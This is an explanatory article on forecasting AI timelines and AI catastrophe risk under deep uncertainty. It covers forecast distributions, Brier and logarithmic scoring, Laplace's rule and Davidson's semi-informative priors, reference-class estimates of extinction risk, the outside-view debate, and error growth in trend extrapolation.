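# Forecasting AI under deep uncertainty: overconfidence, base rates, and when an uncertain question is worth studying

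## What it means to forecast AI under deep uncertainty

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability and what will follow when they do. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one such level. Governments, funders and people choosing a career all rely on these estimates, often without spelling them out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Authors define both terms differently, so a forecast means little until its author has stated a definition.

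The arrival of AGI would be unprecedented, and well-informed people's estimates of when it will happen differ by decades. People often either commit to one date or outcome with more confidence than the evidence allows, or wrongly conclude that they can ignore the question because it is uncertain.

### Reading a forecast distribution

A forecast distribution assigns probabilities to all the outcomes or dates a forecaster thinks possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his own in unusual detail. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. Kokotajlo was forecasting the arrival of the first AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which his group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

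Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. TED-AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the distribution has a long right tail that holds much of the probability. His median, the date that splits the probability in half, was 2030. His 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, leaving a 20% chance that arrival falls outside it.

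Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the chance of arrival is 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% in all later terms together. Anyone who planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three. This is why Ord objects to single dates. A listener who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five, when the forecaster meant anything from next year to the middle of the century. The press made a similar error with *AI 2027*. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, objects to articles implying that the group had been confident of a milestone in 2027.

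Since Ord wrote, Kokotajlo has moved his median for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The revision appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and an August update changed the dates only a little.

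The large change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Kokotajlo. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose a research staff made up only of AIs over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

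That range spans several authors' estimates, so it is not any one author's 80% interval. The question also changed in August, when the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Before then its authors had not settled whether they were allowing for a government slowdown, so the March and November figures are not strictly comparable. Most of the movement still looks like a real change of mind. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog in August reported Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as 23%, and by November even the most cautious author was at 35%.

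Other observers have not moved as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data on internal use at OpenAI and Google that AI is completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

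### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 were wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 were wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, and distinguishes wet days from dry ones fairly well.

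To reward both qualities together, forecasters use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over the 100 days, the forecaster who repeats the base rate averages 0.21 and the rival 0.12.

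The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ sharply when a near-certain forecast fails. A failed 99% forecast scores 0.98 on the Brier rule, about double the score of a failed 70% forecast. On the logarithmic rule it scores 4.61, nearly four times as much. A failed 100% forecast scores 1 on the Brier rule and infinity on the logarithmic rule. The choice between them depends partly on how heavily a near-certain forecast should be penalized when it fails.

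Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability q and announces p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The expected logarithmic score has its minimum at the same point. Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome would instead reward overconfidence, because a person who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from announcing 70% and a better score of 0.30 from announcing 100%.

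The logarithmic rule, under which lower scores are better, also works for dates. Kokotajlo's forecast from March gives four periods probabilities of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% for the arrival of TED-AI. Suppose an invented forecaster puts 91% on the next presidential term and 3% on each of the other periods. If TED-AI arrives in the next term, Kokotajlo scores 1.05 and the confident forecaster 0.09. Otherwise, the confident forecaster scores 3.51 and Kokotajlo between 1.27 and 2.04. Weighted by Kokotajlo's own probabilities, the average score is 1.33 for him and 2.31 for the confident forecaster.

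A third person who gave 25% to each period would score 1.39 whatever happened, only slightly worse than Kokotajlo expects to score. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from the distribution that its author has no idea when TED-AI will come. He accepts this as a fairly good summary, but one that understates how much information the distribution contains. The arithmetic supports both points. The even split is close to Kokotajlo's view, but it still conveys information because it puts three-quarters of the probability before 2037.

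AGI will arrive at most once, so no one can check a forecaster's calibration on that question directly. Readers can check the forecaster's record on nearer, more ordinary events, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that skill at forecasting those may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. Near deadlines help somewhat because they allow forecasts to be scored sooner. If January 2029 passes without TED-AI, Kokotajlo's 28% for the current term will have a Brier score of 0.08 as a yes-or-no forecast.

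A forecast can also be scored only if graders can tell whether the event happened. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") that the report doesn't define AGI. Two honest graders could therefore disagree about the same systems at the end of 2027. This is a real risk because, according to Ord, an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the frontier systems of the day already counted as AGI.

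### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Much later work starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk covers cases where people can calculate a probability, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. In one of his examples, a nearly constant share of champagne bottles bursts, so the producer can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Uncertainty covers cases that have no such group of similar cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can form an estimate and act on it, but the situation is nearly unique, so no frequency supports the estimate. Kokotajlo's 27% is like the manufacturer's estimate, in that it records how strongly he believed something.

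In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book on long-term policy, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how events unfold, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. A wide probability distribution alone does not meet this definition. A roulette wheel spreads its probability over 37 pockets, but everyone at the table agrees on the model and the odds.

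AI forecasting fits the definition most clearly in the choice of model. In August, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One was based on how much AI speeds up programmers, another on AI companies' revenue, and the third on the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Each author used judgement to weight the three methods. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but these figures felt too confident to Brendan Halstead, who lowered them to 60% and 80%.

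Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues interpreted them as showing that AI had sped up AI progress 1.7-fold, an outcome to which even their most aggressive model run had given a probability of less than 4%. If that interpretation is right, the forecast scores at least 3.2 on the logarithmic rule. One such miss proves little about calibration, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. But it does show that agreement among three methods offers little reassurance when the same few people chose the inputs to all of them.

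The parties also disagree about what to do, and probably about what matters. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development, or at least a much slower pace. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expects AGI soon, but in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) he argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Part of this dispute is factual, such as whether regulators understand the technology well enough yet. The rest is about how to weigh the benefits of fast progress against the chance of a catastrophe, and better forecasting would not settle that.

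### How far current timelines differ

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts alongside a group of superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. It published the panel's dates for AGI in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, has nearly 2,000 responses to its main AGI question. The table lists these forecasts with those already described, and the milestone each one refers to.

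| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | March 2026 | At least equal to top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The same, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, in Free Press Journal | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
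| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029; 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | Better than a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (as Lee summarises it) | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

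The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the median without that assumption would be later. The Metaculus date has barely moved during 2026, and the site's list of questions showed October 2032 in late July. Hassabis's estimate has changed much more. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) traces it from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May, and then to 2028 or 2029 in October. He also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some care.

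These forecasts overlap more than their headline dates suggest. The panel's 2050 date lies inside the 80% interval Kokotajlo gave in March, and Kokotajlo's 2030 date lies inside Ord's. Ord also argues that lasting disagreement among experts is itself a reason to hold a broad distribution. The November update is harder to reconcile with the rest. Ord gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, whereas Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance of TED-AI within little more than one year. Ord was writing before the METR report, and his milestone requires visible effects on the world, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

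Some of the spread must come from definitions. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus test too strict on robotics, which lags behind other fields, and too lenient because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using a definition that 80,000 Hours treats as the same as Metaculus's. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and a closer interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and probably explains part of the difference.

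The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In a 2023 survey, which 80,000 Hours also reviews, thousands of AI researchers estimated when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when AI would be able to automate all occupations, researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079, though the dates ought to be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The answers are more than 30 years apart, a wider gap than the one between Kokotajlo's median in March and the expert panel's.

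## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from details of AI, such as companies' revenue and the length of task a system can complete. A forecaster can also start from how often comparable things have happened outside AI. The hard part is deciding what counts as comparable. Plausible choices give estimates that differ about fortyfold for the arrival of AGI within ten years, and more than a thousandfold for an AI catastrophe.

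### From past cases to a forecast

Base rates work well for predicting when students will finish their homework. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they had the information they needed but didn't use it. Thinking harder about the details can even make a forecast worse. In another experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

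To predict when a student will finish the next essay, a forecaster can take the student's earlier essays as the reference class, check how early the student finished each one, and then adjust for anything special about the new one. A student who has a flight two days before the deadline, for example, may well finish sooner. The adjustment should usually be small, since almost any student can think of a reason why this essay will be different.

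In a 1993 essay on how organisations make decisions, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the outside view. An inside-view forecast is based on the case's own plan, obstacles and remaining steps. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff quotes their conclusion that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it.

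### Laplace's rule of succession

Nobody has built AGI, so counting successes gives a base rate of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the opposite problem, a record of only successes. Someone who has seen the sun rise on three mornings, and knows nothing else about it, shouldn't be certain it will rise on the fourth.

To apply his reasoning to AI, suppose that every year of research has the same unknown chance x of producing AGI. Laplace would treat all values of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. A run of n failed years has probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so each failure makes the high values of x less believable. The chance of success next year is the average of x, weighted by (1 − x)ⁿ:

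∫ x(1 − x)ⁿ dx ÷ ∫ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then counting gives the same answer.

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of ten more years without it is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

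Tom Davidson works through the same calculation and rejects it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each month counts as a separate attempt, and falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years.

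Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance, p, instead of accepting one half. The flat starting distribution gives way to one proportional to (1 − x) raised to the power 1/p − 2, which has an average of p. Each failure multiplies it by another (1 − x), so n failures have the same effect as adding n to 1/p. The chance of success next year is therefore

1/(n + 1/p)

and the chance within the next k years is k/(n + k + 1/p − 1). Setting p = 1/2 recovers Laplace's rule. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 70 failures is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

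| First-year chance p | Years of research needed for an even chance, as judged in 1956 | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 1/3,070 | 0.3% |

The table gives only modest support to the common argument that AI researchers have been failing for decades and so will probably go on failing. Seventy failures cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, which still leaves a 12% chance of success in the next decade. Getting a much lower number requires a much lower p, which means believing that AGI already looked like a project of several centuries in 1956. Seventy years without success do little to change that view, since they lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370.

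Davidson's full version has another setting, which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. The formula above uses his preferred value. Halving that value makes each failure count double, but at p = 1/300 this only lowers his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson used four reference classes to set p and described all the arguments from them as fairly weak. The class he found most informative consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build and that experts considered feasible. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, so his conservative estimate gives such a field only a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century, which corresponds to p = 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, and he thought anything below 1/3,000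 was hard to defend.

The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable open conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson gave this comparison class the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

He used the other two classes to set upper limits on p. If AGI would transform work and society, it belongs with perhaps two earlier developments in history, and their rarity suggests a p below 1/130. For the last class, he checked the method against the transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020. He counted about ten, and applying a p above 1/100 to all of them would predict more breakthroughs per decade than he found believable. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and added that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of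 three or more.

The forecaster must also choose a start date. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a sceptic could start counting in 5000 BC. The thousands of extra failures would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the value of p. But people invented far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 together counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast returned to between 1 and 7%.

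A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong explanation of Davidson's method, rejects the whole approach because AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that the picture of repeated independent attempts is unrealistic, but replies that the formula can be read simply as a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, without assuming any attempts. He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly probabilities of AGI started much lower than his own but came within a factor of two of them after a few decades. This defends the shape of the distribution fairly well, but p still comes from a handful of loose comparisons.

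### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one attempt is crude because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. As an alternative, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and the American research workforce as a whole by 4.3%. At those rates, 1% increases happen about two and a half times as often in AI as in a typical field.

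Suppose p = 1/300 is right for a field with typical growth. The 70 years since 1956 then count as about 174 typical years, and the next ten as about 25. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 25/498, or 5%, about double the result from counting calendar years. Faster steady growth can't raise the chance above 12.5%, because it adds to past failures as well as future attempts, and the next ten years always contain one-eighth of all the attempts between 1956 and 2036.

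Getting past that ceiling takes either accelerating growth or a later start date, and Davidson's third version allows for both. It counts each 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used to train a single system. The largest run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson gave nearly equal weight to two assumptions about the cost of the largest run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. He called the lower figure conservative because spending had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018. He also put half the weight on late start dates, which discard most of the record of failure, because he thought failing to build AGI with computers far weaker than a brain was weak evidence of what stronger ones would do.

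His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. He chose starting weights by intuition, giving 30% to each method and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted them according to how well each method had predicted the failure to develop AGI up to 2020. The combined estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5 to 35%).

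These figures date from 2021, and Davidson never meant them as a complete forecast. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. At the time, he thought this made his near-term numbers too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After five years of rapid progress, leaving out that evidence probably makes them too low.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared Davidson's model with other forecasts available around 2022. Two other outside-view models gave similar results, with a 15% and a 21% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The best-known inside-view model, by Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much computing power a brain-like system would need and when developers could afford it, and gave a 78% chance by 2100. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to the outside-view models putting a lot of probability on waits of several centuries.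 Its staff gave Cotra's model an average weight of 0.50 and Davidson's 0.28, though some trusted inside-view and outside-view models equally.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined reference classes. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years for each class.

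| Reference class | What it assumes about AGI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | It will affect humans as intelligent or invasive species affected other animals | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | It is one more invention that looked dangerous in advance | 3.9% |
| Product defects | A catastrophe is like a serious fault in a car, a drug or a batch of meat | 2.3% |
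| AI systems so far | Deaths from AI incidents follow a pattern that extends to 8 billion | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | It is comparable to asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism | 0.005% |

Even within one reference class, the prior depends on how the cases are counted. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which on its own suggests a prior of 50%. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by eight gives about 6%, and dividing by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%. All three figures use the same extinction data but different definitions of which animals are intelligent.

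The class of earlier inventions has a different weakness. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, as it did with Laplace. Freitas-Groff used a rule related to Laplace's which, after n harmless inventions, gives the next one a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing extinction. That chance is about 6% after seven harmless inventions and 0.6% after eighty. Someone who groups inventions into a few broad categories will therefore get a higher estimate than someone who lists them one by one.

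Each of the remaining classes has an obvious flaw. Asteroids do not pursue goals, so they may be too mild a comparison, although their danger is much better established than AGI's. A recalled car is very different from an AI system that works against its makers. Freitas-Groff calls the extrapolation from AI incidents tenuous and a poor fit. He gives most weight to the species comparison, followed by the other extinction threats.

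He also estimated how much of humanity's resources AGI might come to control, based partly on the share that governments and companies control today. Those estimates ranged from 5 to 60%, with averages of 16 to 26%. They are much higher than his estimates for extinction, but people would not necessarily lose control to the same degree, since they might direct how the AI uses the resources.

### The dispute over the outside view

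The economist Robin Hanson has used the outside view to forecast a new, much faster mode of growth. His reference class is the arrival of earlier growth modes, of which he counts about four. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extending the pattern, he expects the economy to double every week or two in the next mode. Hanson warned that people would make excuses for why the next jump was an exception, as they had done for the dotcom economy. One of the models Epoch AI reviewed uses his growth modes to estimate an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

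A LessWrong user called taw reached the opposite conclusion by the same method. He classed belief in superhuman AI with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, and then anyone who expects things to continue as usual will look foolish. He calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and prefers to avoid it.

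Yudkowsky argues that the experiments with students don't justify forecasting from Hanson's class. With student essays, a forecaster has many earlier cases that resemble the next one as closely as they resemble one another, and direct evidence that students predict less accurately when they think about details. Hanson's class has four members that differ enormously, and nobody has shown that ignoring details improves forecasts about such events. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that extinction from AI has any reference class.

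Hanson replied in the comments that he had argued about the details with Yudkowsky at length and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter. He sees a continuum from outside views, which use surface features whose value is widely known, to inside views, which use more abstract concepts and longer chains of inference. He urged Yudkowsky to look at the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

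Yudkowsky is right that a result about homework is no reason to stop thinking about AI. But his alternative has no proven record on unprecedented events either, and vague predictions are hard to score. Hanson at least gives figures that could turn out to be wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists eight different things people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea is too weird. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The good record of reference classes then makes the other methods seem more reliable than they have been shown to be. He wants forecasters to name the method they are using, and to say "analogy" when the cases are few or the resemblance is loose. He cites Davidson's four classes as genuine reference classes, although by his own standard the two earlier transformations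 of society look more like an analogy.

A reviewer on LessWrong thought a permanent ban went too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words, and proposed a milder version in which people ask each other what they mean. Another reader thought "outside" was a good name for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's version very sensible but stood by his original proposal.

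### How much evidence a low base rate demands

People often react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs extremely good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced Davidson's report, tried to work out how good those arguments need to be. He suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind a reference class that makes the claim look improbable. For instance, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from the vast number of start-ups that failed to do the same.

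The toughest reference class he considered is the set of all centuries. He put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15 to 30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, and if the future is about as long as the past, the chance that a random century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Karnofsky answers that this century isn't a random one. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI research is less than a century old. If humanity has a 10% chance of founding a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, the average chance per century is 1 in 1,000. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

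Such a gap can be measured in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence about 180 times likelier if the claim is true. Moving from Davidson's prior of 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 takes much weaker evidence. The odds rise from 1/4 to 2, so the evidence has to be only eight times likelier if transformative AI is coming this century.

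Karnofsky also considers it reasonable to object that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI he has in mind might make it double every year. He says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Yet growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and one projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. How plausible such growth seems again depends on which period of history is used for comparison.

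Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) reproduces an email in which Karnofsky describes Davidson's priors mainly as a rebuttal of the idea that forecasts of transformative AI face a giant burden of proof. The priors rebut that idea well. But Karnofsky goes too far when he writes that specific arguments for dates after 2100 are close to nonexistent, because Davidson's central prior leaves an 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2100, and only evidence about AI itself can lower that number.

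### When reference classes disagree a thousandfold

Freitas-Groff accepts that reference class tennis is a real problem but thinks reference classes are still useful. Some are more plausible than others, and comparing their estimates shows which assumptions a high or low estimate needs. In his results, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can then argue about that comparison, or about whether to divide by eight ape species or 450 primate species, instead of just exchanging overall estimates.

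The method of averaging matters as much as the classes do. Freitas-Groff's ordinary weighted average for extinction over fifty years is 3.75%. His geometric average, which works on ratios and so gives more influence to very small numbers, is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. If the classes are rival accounts of the true risk and only one can be right, the ordinary average follows from probability theory, with each class weighted by the chance that it is right.

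That average is hard to push close to zero. If the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range, 1 in 6 and 1 in 10,000, are the only candidates, equal weights give about 8%. Even a 10% weight on the higher figure gives 1.7%, and getting below 1 in 1,000 requires a weight of about 0.5% or less. To dismiss the risk on base rates alone, someone would have to be more than 99% sure that the alarming comparison is wrong, and the evidence is too thin to support that much confidence. The same arithmetic lets a far-fetched analogy dominate the average if the risk it implies is high enough, so even a small weight needs justification. Freitas-Groff's figures don't justify certainty of extinction either, since most of his classes put the chance well below one half.

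## Extrapolating trends, and how the error grows with distance

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with world-changing inventions or great apes can instead fit a curve to past measurements of AI and extend it. The curve gives one value for each future date but doesn't show how far the true value might be from it. To turn the curve into a probability distribution, the forecaster needs a model of how actual values depart from trends and evidence about how often they do.

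### From a line to a distribution

Much of that evidence comes from the costs of ordinary technologies. Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and the costs of many other products have also fallen by a roughly constant percentage a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat such a trend as a random walk with drift:

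yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in a random walk are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price. Fitting an ordinary regression line treats the same shock as temporary and assumes the price will return to the line, so it understates the uncertainty of distant forecasts.

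The forecast error τ years ahead has two parts. The shocks between now and then add up to a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from m past yearly changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, so after τ years it has grown τ-fold and its variance is K²τ²/m. Together they give

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten past changes, the standard error is K√1.1 (about 1.05K) at one year, K√20 (about 4.5K) at ten years, and 7.7K at twenty years. The shocks and the unknown slope contribute equally when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point the slope matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to distance.

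These errors are in logarithms, so they act as multipliers on the cost. If K is 0.1, meaning that the cost typically strays about 10% from the trend in a year, the true cost in ten years will fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the forecast roughly two times in three. Having to estimate K as well widens the range slightly.

### How well the formula has worked

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the five yearly changes up to that year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

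The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what it predicts. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in the data good years tended to follow good years. Allowing for this correlation brought the predicted errors close to the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match those same errors, which makes the result look better than it is, although a single value did fit the errors at all 20 distances.

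The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a K of 0.15. Using 33 years of price changes, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, while the uncorrected formula gives about 1%.

They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology that improves twice as fast is nearly twice as noisy. Their test left out 13 technologies with no clear downward trend in cost, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. It therefore measures how far to trust a trend once a technology has a record of improvement, but doesn't estimate how many promising technologies ever build such a record.

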